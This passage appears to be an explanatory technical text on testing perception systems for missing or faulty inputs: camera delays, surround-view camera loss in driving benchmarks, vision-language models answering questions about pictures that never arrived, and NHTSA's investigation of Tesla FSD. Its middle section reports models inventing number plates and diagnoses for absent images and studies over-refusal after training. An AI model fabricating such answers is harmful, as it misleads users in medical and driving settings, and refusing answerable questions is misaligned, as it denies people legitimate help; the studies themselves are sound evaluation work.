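With k = 3 per second, the deviation dies away smoothly if the delay is at most 0.12 seconds. With longer delays the craft overshoots and swings, and beyond 0.52 seconds the swings grow. Near that limit, one full swing takes about two seconds, so a run that injects the delay for only half a second ends after a quarter of a swing and may look like a pass. Ingenuity's controls were more complicated and its timestamps were also wrong, but a test of any system that steers by its pictures can mislead in the same way if it is too short.

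The timed bursts in the Milan toolkit suit such tests. For timing faults, a tester should also drop a single frame and shift the timestamps of all later frames, which tests something different from dropping fifty frames in a row. The test should continue after the stream returns to normal, and it should include everything else that normally runs on the same processor, since the colour pictures that probably caused Ingenuity's trouble were not used for navigation.

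## Carrying on with one camera missing: surround-view perception in cars

Ingenuity had one navigation camera and could fly without it for only a few seconds. Many cars have six or more cameras that together cover every direction. Tian and colleagues point out that Waymo's driving system, like Apollo, combines cameras with lidar. If one camera fails, the other sensors can often fill in, which keeps the car moving but can also hide the fault.

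### How six pictures become one map

Most of the research uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. A typical program merges the six pictures in three steps:

1. A network converts each picture into features.
2. The program transfers the features to a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above with the car in the middle. Some networks, such as BEVDet, estimate how far away each part of a picture is and put its features at that distance. Others, such as BEVFormer, go through the cells of the map and use each camera's position and direction to find the part of the picture that belongs there.
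3. Another network finds the objects on the map and gives their position, size, heading and speed.

If the car has lidar, the program puts the lidar measurements on the same grid and combines the two sets of features cell by cell.

A black picture leaves a gap in this map. Five of the nuScenes cameras have a field of view of about 70°, and the rear camera has about 110°. That adds up to 460°, so neighbouring cameras overlap by about 17° on average. If the front camera fails, its neighbours still cover the edges of its view, leaving a blind sector of about 37°. If the rear camera fails, the blind sector is about 77°, which is more than 30 m wide at a distance of 20 m.

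Earlier frames can partly make up for a missing camera. If a side camera saw a parked van a second ago and the van is now in the blind sector behind the car, a program that uses those frames can keep it on the map. It cannot add a motorcycle that has since come up from behind. Lidar would detect the motorcycle, but some cars have only cameras.

The program can mark the rest of the sector as unknown or fill it with a guess. *Visual Implicit Geometry Transformer for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a 3D scene reconstruction network with cameras removed, and reports that the results stay consistent wherever the remaining cameras can see. Its illustrations tint the areas that no camera sees. Driving software also needs these areas marked, because an unmarked gap in the map looks the same as empty road.

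### Benchmarks that remove cameras

*RoboBEV* (2023) introduced two tests based on nuScenes. In Camera Crash, a fixed set of two, four or five of the six cameras delivers no pictures. In Frame Lost, each camera independently loses its picture at each moment with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. Both tests remove the same number of pictures on average, but at the hardest Frame Lost setting all six are missing about a third of the time ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 33%).

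Xie, Kong and colleagues extended the benchmark to 33 networks in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024). The table gives results for five camera-only detectors, averaged over the three settings of each fault. These detectors date from around 2021 to 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current cars.

| Detector | All cameras working | Camera Crash | Frame Lost |
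|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 37.7 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 38.1 | 34.6 |
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 28.7 | 26.1 |

Sparse4D had the best score with all cameras working but lost almost half of it in Camera Crash, which put it level with the much weaker DETR3D. SOLOFusion, which combines short-term and long-term memory over 16 frames, kept 71% of its score, the largest share of any detector. But BEVFormer, which also uses earlier frames, kept 61%, less than the 68% kept by DETR3D, which has no memory.

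The scores are nuScenes Detection Scores (NDS) in percent, and they understate how much detection worsens. Half of the NDS comes from mean average precision (mAP), the average precision across ten kinds of object. The other half measures how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds. When Xie and colleagues removed all lidar data outside a 90° wedge in front of the car, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, stopped finding most objects. Its mAP fell from 68.5% to 7.9%, but its NDS fell only from 71.4% to 33.4%.

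BEVFusion lost little accuracy when cameras were missing. Its NDS was 69.6% in Camera Crash, and its mAP was still 62.5% with all six images black. A version trained on lidar alone reached 64.7% mAP, so black images were slightly worse than having no cameras at all.

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, tested 24 detectors against 27 kinds of corruption at five severities. None removes a camera. The closest is a delay in which one type of sensor repeats its previous data. This lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5% to 49.0%, a much larger loss than from six black cameras. The result suggests that old data can do more harm than missing data, but the figure does not separate stuck cameras from stuck lidar, and the lidar may well account for most of the loss.

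In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used RoboBEV's Camera Crash settings to test six detectors that combine cameras and lidar. Losing cameras or losing many of the lidar's echoes had little effect alone, but the two faults together lowered scores substantially. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses similar pairs of faults to test networks that draw road maps.

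The drop in accuracy also depends on which camera fails. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detector PETRv2 scored an mAP of 39.8% with all cameras, 30.2% without the front camera and 21.8% without the rear one. The rear camera's wide view probably explains much of the difference.

Results for one arrangement of cameras may not apply to another. Two studies tested cars with ordinary cameras at the front and fisheye cameras at the sides. In *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026), every detector lost about half its score without the left side camera, while the detector PETR kept 61% of its score without either front camera. In *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026), PETR's mAP was only 3.9% without the front cameras, while a version adapted to fisheye distortion reached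 17.5%. Losing a side camera did less harm than losing the front cameras. A carmaker therefore has to test each camera position on its own vehicle.

### Rebuilding a missing view

The simplest remedy is to remove cameras at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them. Xie and colleagues trained several networks on all the faults they studied. This doubled BEVFormer's NDS in snow, from 18.6% to 38.1%, but raised its score in Camera Crash only from 31.5% to 32.7%. PETR's score fell by about one point in Camera Crash and by three points with all cameras working.

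M-BEV goes further and trains a small extra network to rebuild the features of the missing view. For each edge of the view, the network starts with the overlapping part of the picture from the neighbouring camera on that side. For the middle, it starts with a placeholder learned in training. With this addition, PETRv2's mAP without the rear camera rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The extra network takes 0.6 milliseconds, and Chen and colleagues also report slightly better results with all cameras working.

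The size of this gain is surprising, because a rebuilt view cannot show a car that only the failed camera could have seen. Part of the explanation may be that the black picture also disturbed the rest of the map. Without the rear camera, PETRv2's average position error for the objects it found rose from 0.75 m to 1.02 m. With M-BEV it was 0.73 m.

*M²-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to occupancy prediction, in which a network divides the space around the car into small cubes and labels each one as empty or as part of a car, a road, a person and so on. With one camera missing, the method raised the overlap between the predicted and the real occupied space from 27.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with all six cameras. With five missing, the overlap rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

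The gain came mostly from large surfaces. With the rear camera missing, the method raised the score for road surface from 28.1% to 34.2% but lowered the score for pedestrians from 8.7% to 6.0%. It did improve pedestrian scores when Lin and colleagues added it to a different base network. With one camera missing, the calculation also took 0.77 seconds instead of 0.50, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 4 m in the extra 0.27 seconds.

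Lin and colleagues write that their network "successfully hallucinates the drivable surface and vehicle structures" in front of a car without a front camera. Like the networks trained on dirty pictures, it does not mark which parts of its output are guesses and which a camera has seen. *SafeMap* (2025) rebuilds missing views for road maps, where guessing is less risky because lane markings, unlike pedestrians, do not move into the car's path.

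### Training for the loss of a whole sensor type

Networks that combine cameras and lidar rely so heavily on lidar that they learn to use the cameras poorly, and many detect nothing without lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares several remedies. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Network | Everything working | All six cameras lost | Lidar lost |
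|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion with sensor dropout | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |

Sensor dropout means removing all the cameras or the lidar from some of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues removed the cameras in a quarter of the examples and the lidar in another quarter. This lowered BEVFusion's score by almost 11 points when all sensors were working. It also lowered the score when the cameras were lost, even though the training covered that case. The fault probably lies in how this particular network was trained, because CMT uses the same mix and has the highest score in the table with all sensors working.

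*MambaFusion* (2026) used 15% dropout and kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar. BEVFusion used no dropout and still kept 84% without cameras, so dropout seems to help mainly when the lidar is lost.

The UniBEV network accepts any subset of its sensors. BEVFusion places camera and lidar features side by side, and the next layer needs both. UniBEV instead takes a weighted average of the features from whichever sensors are present. If a camera feature is 6, the matching lidar feature is 10 and both have equal weight, the average is 8. Without lidar the result is 6, still a normal value for the next layer, whereas filling in a zero for the lidar feature would give 3. UniBEV scored 3.7 points below BEVFusion with all sensors working, and it added 31.9 million parameters to a network of 40.8 million. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses a single-branch network for the same purpose.

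Grace-BEV, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose, adjusts the weights to the condition of the lidar. It builds two versions of the camera map. Version A uses lidar to place the camera features at the right distance, and version B uses the pictures alone. The network then mixes them:

camera map = α · A + (1 − α) · B

A small network calculates α from the lidar features. α averaged 0.81 with a working lidar and about 0.49 without one. A further step weights the individual camera and lidar features before object detection.

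Grace-BEV scored higher than BEVFusion in every test, including the one with all sensors working. It added only 1.2 million parameters and 0.05 milliseconds. Training is more complicated, because the camera part has to learn to work alone before the network learns to combine it with lidar. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything at once, the score with all sensors working was only 41.6%.

### When compensation hides the fault

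The better these remedies work, the less anyone notices that a camera is broken. The benchmark scores in this section come from comparing results with labelled objects. A car on the road has no such labels, so a driver cannot see that the mAP has fallen by three points. Fusion does not identify the faulty sensor, as Possenti and colleagues point out, so the camera stays broken and the car has no redundancy left for the next fault.

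ISO 26262 calls a fault latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not notice it. Suppose two sensors can stand in for each other, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the car reports the first failure and a garage repairs it within a week, both sensors are lost only if the other fails during that week. The yearly risk of this is about 0.02 × 0.01 / 52, or one in 260,000. If the first failure stays latent until the yearly inspection, the risk is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 26 times as high. Faults with a shared cause, such as a bad power supply, would raise both risks.

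Liu and colleagues found that a car with lost cameras performs almost normally until its lidar also starts to lose echoes, and then its performance drops sharply.

Extra sensors make a single fault less dangerous, but they also make faults more common. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of n sensors fails as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each sensor's chance of failing. For the twelve sensors on a nuScenes car, with p = 1%, this is 11%.

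This is an argument for adding fault detection, not against merging sensors. A completely missing camera is usually easy to detect, and some of the remedies depend on other software detecting it. *Semantically Disentangled Attention for Multi-Camera Road Segmentation under Missing Camera Conditions* (2026) describes a network for a racing car with two front cameras. With every pair of pictures, the network receives two flags that show which cameras are present. The researchers set these flags themselves in the experiments, but in a real car other software would have to set them, and it could also store a fault code and warn the driver.

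BEVFusion receives no such flag and processes the black pictures, so the loss of a camera can go unnoticed. The weight α in Grace-BEV cannot replace a flag, because it depends only on the lidar and its values for good and degraded data overlap considerably. Zhang and colleagues say that it is not a calibrated estimate of how reliable the lidar is.

Partial faults, such as a blurred or slightly turned camera, are harder to detect, but the car can look for them by comparing its sensors. If the front-left camera detects a cyclist where its view overlaps the front camera's, the front camera should detect one too. A disagreement shows that something is wrong, but the car needs a third sensor to tell which camera is at fault. Possenti and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues that uses radar as a fault-free reference to diagnose cameras and lidar. This method would give misleading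 results if the radar were faulty. Comparing sensors also doesn't work on an empty road, where there are no objects to compare.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) addresses part of this difficulty by having the robot move. The program predicts what the robot's perception software would report under each possible fault and compares the predictions with the actual output. If two faults would produce the same output, the program chooses a movement that should make their outputs differ. A car could do this only within narrow limits, because it cannot swerve to test a camera.

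According to Possenti and colleagues, most diagnosis programs train on mostly bad-weather examples, with few real hardware or software faults.

### Testing for both the answer and the report

Like Cityscapes, the benchmarks described here reward guessing and give no credit for reporting a problem. Average precision is calculated from detections ranked by confidence, and an extra detection at the bottom of the ranking can raise it but cannot lower it. A network that reports low-confidence cars in the blind sector therefore scores at least as well as one that marks the sector as unknown.

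Detection coverage also misses the problem, because it counts only the faulted inputs that a program cannot handle. Suppose a tester switches off one camera in each of 600 drives. The program handles 540 drives correctly without reporting anything and flags the other 60. Its coverage is 100%, although it left 540 lost cameras unreported. A test of a merged system therefore also needs to measure the share of lost cameras that the system reports, whether or not its answer is right, and in this example that share is 10%.

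A suitable test would switch off the rear camera in the middle of a drive without telling the program, and would require it to:

- find objects in the areas that the other sensors cover about as well as before
- mark the area that no sensor covers as unknown
- report the loss within a set time and name the right camera
- keep the report active until the camera works again

The tester can schedule the camera loss with the Milan toolkit and should repeat the test for every camera, alongside a clean baseline. The tester should then add a second fault, such as a weakened lidar, while the first camera is still off. If the car has already slowed down or asked the driver to take over by then, that should count as a pass.

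## Answers about pictures that never arrived: vision-language models

A detector that receives only black pictures detects little, but a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and replies in text, can still write a fluent and specific answer. If an app prompts it to read the number plate in a photograph that failed to upload, it may invent one. The detectors in the Florence study had no way to report an unusable picture, but a vision-language model could write that there is no picture.

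### Why a model answers without a picture

Developers usually build a vision-language model by connecting a picture-processing network to a language model already trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. They then train the combined model on examples that each contain a picture, a question and an answer. The penalty for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

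Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out how much larger the average penalty is for a model that ignores the pictures:

extra penalty = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given the picture V as well. Suppose the answer to "Is there a polyp?" is yes in 90% of the training examples, and the picture always shows the answer. A model that ignores the pictures can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time, for an average loss of 0.33 nats, compared with zero for a model that reads them perfectly. If the answer is yes in 99% of the examples, the difference shrinks to 0.06. So when the answer is easy to guess from the question alone, training does little to favour a model that uses the picture.

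Ordinary training data also contain no examples with a missing or mismatched picture, so training doesn't penalize anything a model does in that situation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the most likely picture for the question. People tend to ask about pictures that show something notable, so the imagined picture would show something notable too. This is a hypothesis, but one of their experiments fits it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, answered 44.7% of questions about blank or wrong pictures as if the picture supported the answer. After further training on correct pictures alone, it did so 96.4% of the time.

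A model's internal activity may still reflect that something is missing. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that this activity differs in vision-language models between questions that can be answered from the picture and questions that can't. Yet when asked directly, the models declined only 11.4% of the questions they should have declined. The study suggests that this is because later training stages overwhelmingly reward giving an answer.

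### DriveBench: driving questions with black pictures

Some developers want vision-language models to make or explain driving decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanations depend on what the cameras deliver. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The frames cover 200 moments from the nuScenes recordings, each seen from six cameras in a clean version and 15 faulted ones. The faults include darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, transmission errors, and the Camera Crash and Frame Lost settings from RoboBEV. In a 17th condition, called text-only, the models received completely black pictures.

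The team tested 12 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two adapted to driving. The 1,261 basic questions cover perception (for example, whether a certain car is turning), prediction (what will matter next), planning (which actions are safe) and behaviour (what the car with the cameras is doing).

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored each answer from 0 to 100. For multiple-choice questions, the team also counted how many were correct. The table shows the seven models that beat random guessing on clean pictures.

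| Model | Perception, % correct: clean | Perception, % correct: black | Planning score: clean | Planning score: 15 faults | Planning score: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 45.3 | 44.4 | 27.6 |
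| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 46.9 |

Four of the seven models scored almost as well on the perception questions when the pictures went black. The other three lost between 20 and 37 points, and two of them fell below the 33% expected from random guessing. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that correctly declined would also score below chance. The table can't show whether these models guessed badly or declined.

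Random guessing also explains part of the apparent robustness. The behaviour questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-4o got 25.5% right with clean pictures and 24.0% with black ones. Its score barely fell because even the clean pictures had not helped it. People got 69.5% right with clean pictures and 54.1% with faulted ones, so the faults did remove useful information.

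### Why the scores could not separate seeing from guessing

Many DriveBench questions hint at the answer by naming the camera that saw an object and giving its position in the picture. A car in a certain place in a certain view is more likely to be doing one thing than another. The dataset that DriveBench started from had a stronger hint. The correct answer to 78.6% of its behaviour questions was that the car was going straight, so a model could score well by always choosing that answer. DriveBench uses a more balanced selection.

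The open-ended questions have a different weakness. Benchmarks often score such answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, which rewards matching its phrasing. DriveLM, one of the two models adapted to driving, scored far above the other models on this measure but below GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL when GPT-3.5-turbo scored the answers.

That second method also rewards answers that would suit almost any road. In one example with lost frames, GPT-4o's list of important objects earned 60 points, 25 of them for clarity and grammar. With water on the lens, most models listed traffic lights and pedestrians that were not visible. Giving the judge more information helped. One answer scored 86 when the judge had only the correct answer for comparison, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it also had a description of the object.

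Xie and colleagues then mentioned the fault in the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 12.9 points when the question referred to a camera crash, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 19.6 points on average across the faults. Some replies said the picture was too poor to answer from. A driver would want that reply, but the accuracy score counts it as a mistake. The team concludes that models notice bad pictures mainly when the prompt mentions them. A further test could mention a fault when the picture is clean, since a model might decline to answer just because of the wording.

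### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tested vision-language models with no picture at all, rather than a black one. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting, and sent each one as plain text. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any uncertainty. The team counted replies that did neither as "mirages".

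The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which implied that a picture had been supplied, most models produced mirages in 90% to 100% of cases.

The models gave specific answers about images they had not received. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, counted 98 people in a crowd and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

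To find out which illnesses the models invent, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin picture, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times each, without attaching any of them. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, far more often. The prompt stated that one picture was attached, so the test imitates an upload that fails after the software has announced it. The same statement raised the mirage rate in the companies' chat apps, which otherwise pointed out missing pictures more often than the developer versions did.

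*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 28 models on 1,116 laboratory questions with and without their pictures. Without the pictures, the models explicitly pointed out the missing evidence and withheld an answer in 9.2% of cases. Grok 4.7 did so in 51.2%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 48.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 48.0%. The highest rate among the other 25 was 15.0%, for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

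These rates are probably low partly because the prompt asked for an answer, and because a guess with a warning did not count as noticing the missing picture. The 3.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 is especially hard to interpret because the model refused 500 of the questions in the run with pictures, many probably for safety reasons, and a general refusal did not count either. Even so, the best three models answered or failed to mention the missing picture about half the time.

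Models also miss it when only part of a picture is gone. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited an essential part out of 452 pictures and asked nine recent models whether it was visible. On average, the models reported it as not visible 50.6% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%, although GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 99.8% of the unedited pictures.

### One question with five inputs

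A tester can look for this failure by keeping the question fixed and changing only the picture.

| Input | Sound response | What a normal answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The right picture | The answer | Nothing is wrong; this is the clean baseline |
| A black frame | The picture is blank | The model does not notice lost content |
| A wrong picture of the same kind | This picture doesn't show what the question asks about | The model relies on the type of picture |
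| A wrong picture of another kind | The same | The model barely uses the picture |
| No picture | Please attach the picture | The model takes the question's word for it |

The result depends on how the test removes or replaces the real picture. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compared the driving decisions that models made with the real road picture and with various substitutes. SmolVLM chose the same action in 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but in only 10% when there was no picture. MiniCPM-V 4.5 never chose the same action with a blank picture, so it would pass a test that used only black frames, but it chose the same action 98.6% of the time with a picture of a different road scene.

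Tests of this kind also need to repeat the unchanged picture. Kimi K3 gave contradictory answers on 79% of identical pictures, so if its answer changes when the picture is blank, the blanking may not be the cause.

For each version, the tester should record the answer, the stated confidence and whether the model declined to answer. If a model gives an answer with 90% confidence for both the right picture and a black one, its confidence is no use as a warning. If the confidence drops to 30% on the black one, other software could use that drop as a warning. Refusals need their own column so that they aren't counted as errors.

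Testers should compare the answers question by question. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes counting how many medical questions a model answers correctly only with the right picture, and how many only with a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly with the right pictures, 600 with wrong ones, and 500 in both cases. The totals differ by 100, but the right picture helped with 200 questions and hurt with 100.

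*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses a finer version of the test. It erases only the lesion that a question asks about and, as a control, makes an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer after the first edit but not after the second.

### When the benchmark is at fault

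A high score without pictures discredits a benchmark because a model can earn most of the points without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six widely used benchmarks and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures. They then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

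The leading models may still use the pictures they receive, but their scores on such a benchmark can't show that they do.

The 70% to 80% also includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes/no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 70% with pictures and guesses at random without them would seem to keep 71% of its accuracy. Testers should compare the score without pictures with chance as well as with the normal score.

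Lucky guesses also affect the proposed repair. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its picture. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³), so the rule probably removed many sound questions too. Ahmed and colleagues found the same problem in their own collection, where the rule marked 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions as answerable without a picture, while five models guessing at random would have marked 69.9%. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

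Carefully screening the questions beforehand doesn't remove the problem either. Han and colleagues had experts discard or rewrite questions they found answerable from the text alone, but the 28 models still got 21.0% right without pictures, compared with 35.5% with them.

### Checking the input before the model runs

The easiest remedy is ordinary software that confirms the picture has loaded before it sends the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check that also covers blank pictures. It replaces a missing picture with a black one (an array of zeros), then triggers a refusal if the pixel values hardly vary. Like the quality threshold in the Thai eye clinics, this check runs separately from the model that interprets the picture, so it works however that model was trained.

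A pixel check cannot catch a sharp picture of the wrong thing, so a gate has to compare the picture with the question to catch one. Ahmed and colleagues tried several such gates on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with prompts that invite a refusal and their own training method. The table gives results on 500 questions, each with a correct picture, a black one and two wrong ones.

| Remedy | Unsupported answers on blank or wrong pictures | Needless refusals on correct pictures |
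|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Gate using SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with text | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Prompt that tells the model to abstain if necessary | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt that makes the model first judge whether the picture supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Training on correct, blank and wrong pictures | 6.0% | 29.2% |

Every remedy helped but also caused many needless refusals. The strictest prompt nearly eliminated unsupported answers but refused to answer for seven in ten good pictures. The gate and the training look equal here, but training can also improve answers, whereas a gate can only discard them. When the picture was correct, the trained model answered 45.4% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the gated model.

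### Training a model to decline

The training method gives the model each question four times, once with the right picture and once each with a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind. For the last three, the correct response is a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models this way, some several times with different random starting points, and ran a final test on 1,000 new questions. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The automatic judge tends to overcount such answers, so the true rates are probably lower before and after training.

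When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline only black pictures, it declined all of them but gave unsupported answers on 91.6% of the wrong pictures. Testing it only with black frames would have missed this failure.

Four trainings of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random start refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of correct pictures, averaging 14.8%. Average accuracy on correct pictures did not fall, so the model probably refused mostly questions that it would have got wrong anyway. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of correct pictures, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

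Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often pictures are missing or wrong. If 10 of 10,000 pictures were blank or wrong, then on the average figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the training would prevent three or four unsupported answers and add about 1,200 refusals of good pictures. A hospital might accept that if a refusal only sends the picture to a doctor who would have looked at it anyway, but a phone app could not. Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one case this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with unsupported answers at 10.3%.

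The training also affected how the model responded to damaged pictures. As the team blurred correct pictures, the refusal rate of a version trained to decline rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. These refusals are useful if the blur has made the question unanswerable, but otherwise they are false alarms.

Safety training can also cause needless refusals. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), models told to be cautious withheld answers even though their internal activity still depended on the picture. Many correct answers came back when the researchers suppressed the part of that activity linked to refusal, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacked the evidence to answer.

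Another approach leaves the model unchanged and runs it twice, with and without the picture. If the two replies are much the same, the model probably didn't use the picture. Asadi and colleagues report that a protocol of this kind, which also rephrases the question and cross-checks several models, reduced mirages to zero in a system for heart diagnosis without lowering its accuracy. The protocol needs several times as much computation, and it may reject correct answers that are easy to guess without the picture.

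The hardest case is a good picture of the right kind that belongs to someone else. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave unsupported answers on 24.4% of wrong pictures of the right kind, compared with 0.4% of black ones. Another patient's chest X-ray can even support a sensible answer to the question, so no test of the model can catch the mix-up. The hospital's software has to compare the patient number on the picture with the one on the request.

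## Warning the driver in time: the US investigation of Tesla's camera monitoring

A car at motorway speed covers 300 m in ten seconds, so it has to warn the driver much sooner than that if its cameras can no longer see the road. Since October 2024 the US road safety agency NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's cars give such warnings too late or not at all.

The system under investigation is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. Another part of the software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver.

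### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes that happen while a driver assistance system is on. Four such reports led the agency to open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), reports that each car had driven into an area of poor visibility because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. According to the news site Sentinel Colorado, the death occurred in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

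On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, the stage after which it either closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's new summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes. The agency learned of two from Tesla and seven from crash reports or the media. One person died and one was injured. The summary lists two "injury incidents", apparently because it counts the fatal crash as one.

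The count excludes six more recent incidents that are under review; including them would bring it to fifteen. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars from model years 2016 to 2026, up from 2,410,002 at the start. The estimate includes all cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they would fail to warn the driver.

NHTSA has also changed the alleged defect. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the defect was a failure to fully detect poor visibility or respond to it appropriately, which would include bad driving in fog. It is now a failure to detect that the cameras' view has degraded and to warn the driver appropriately, so the agency is concentrating on the monitor. The agency excludes conditions that the car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain, which the wipers remove. Glare and fog are external causes that can obscure the view of a working camera, the kind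 of case that ISO 21448 covers and ISO 26262 does not.

### What the agency found

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

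These findings concern individual crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect, and says only that the data "raise concerns". It also suspects that some crashes are missing, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD.

The nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor works, because drivers who were warned in time and slowed down would not appear in the crash files. The crashes also cannot show whether FSD is worse than a person in glare, since people crash in glare and fog too. A comparison would need the distance driven in such conditions with and without FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it does not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

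### How much warning a driver needs

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a warning one second before impact leaves 30 m. The distance a driver needs is

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road at 7 m/s², this is 45 m + 64 m = 109 m. The car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. A driver who gets one second is still reacting when the car hits the obstacle.

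Later warnings don't fail all at once, because braking for part of the distance still reduces the speed of the impact. If the warning comes T seconds ahead, the speed at impact is

√(v² − 2a · v · (T − t))

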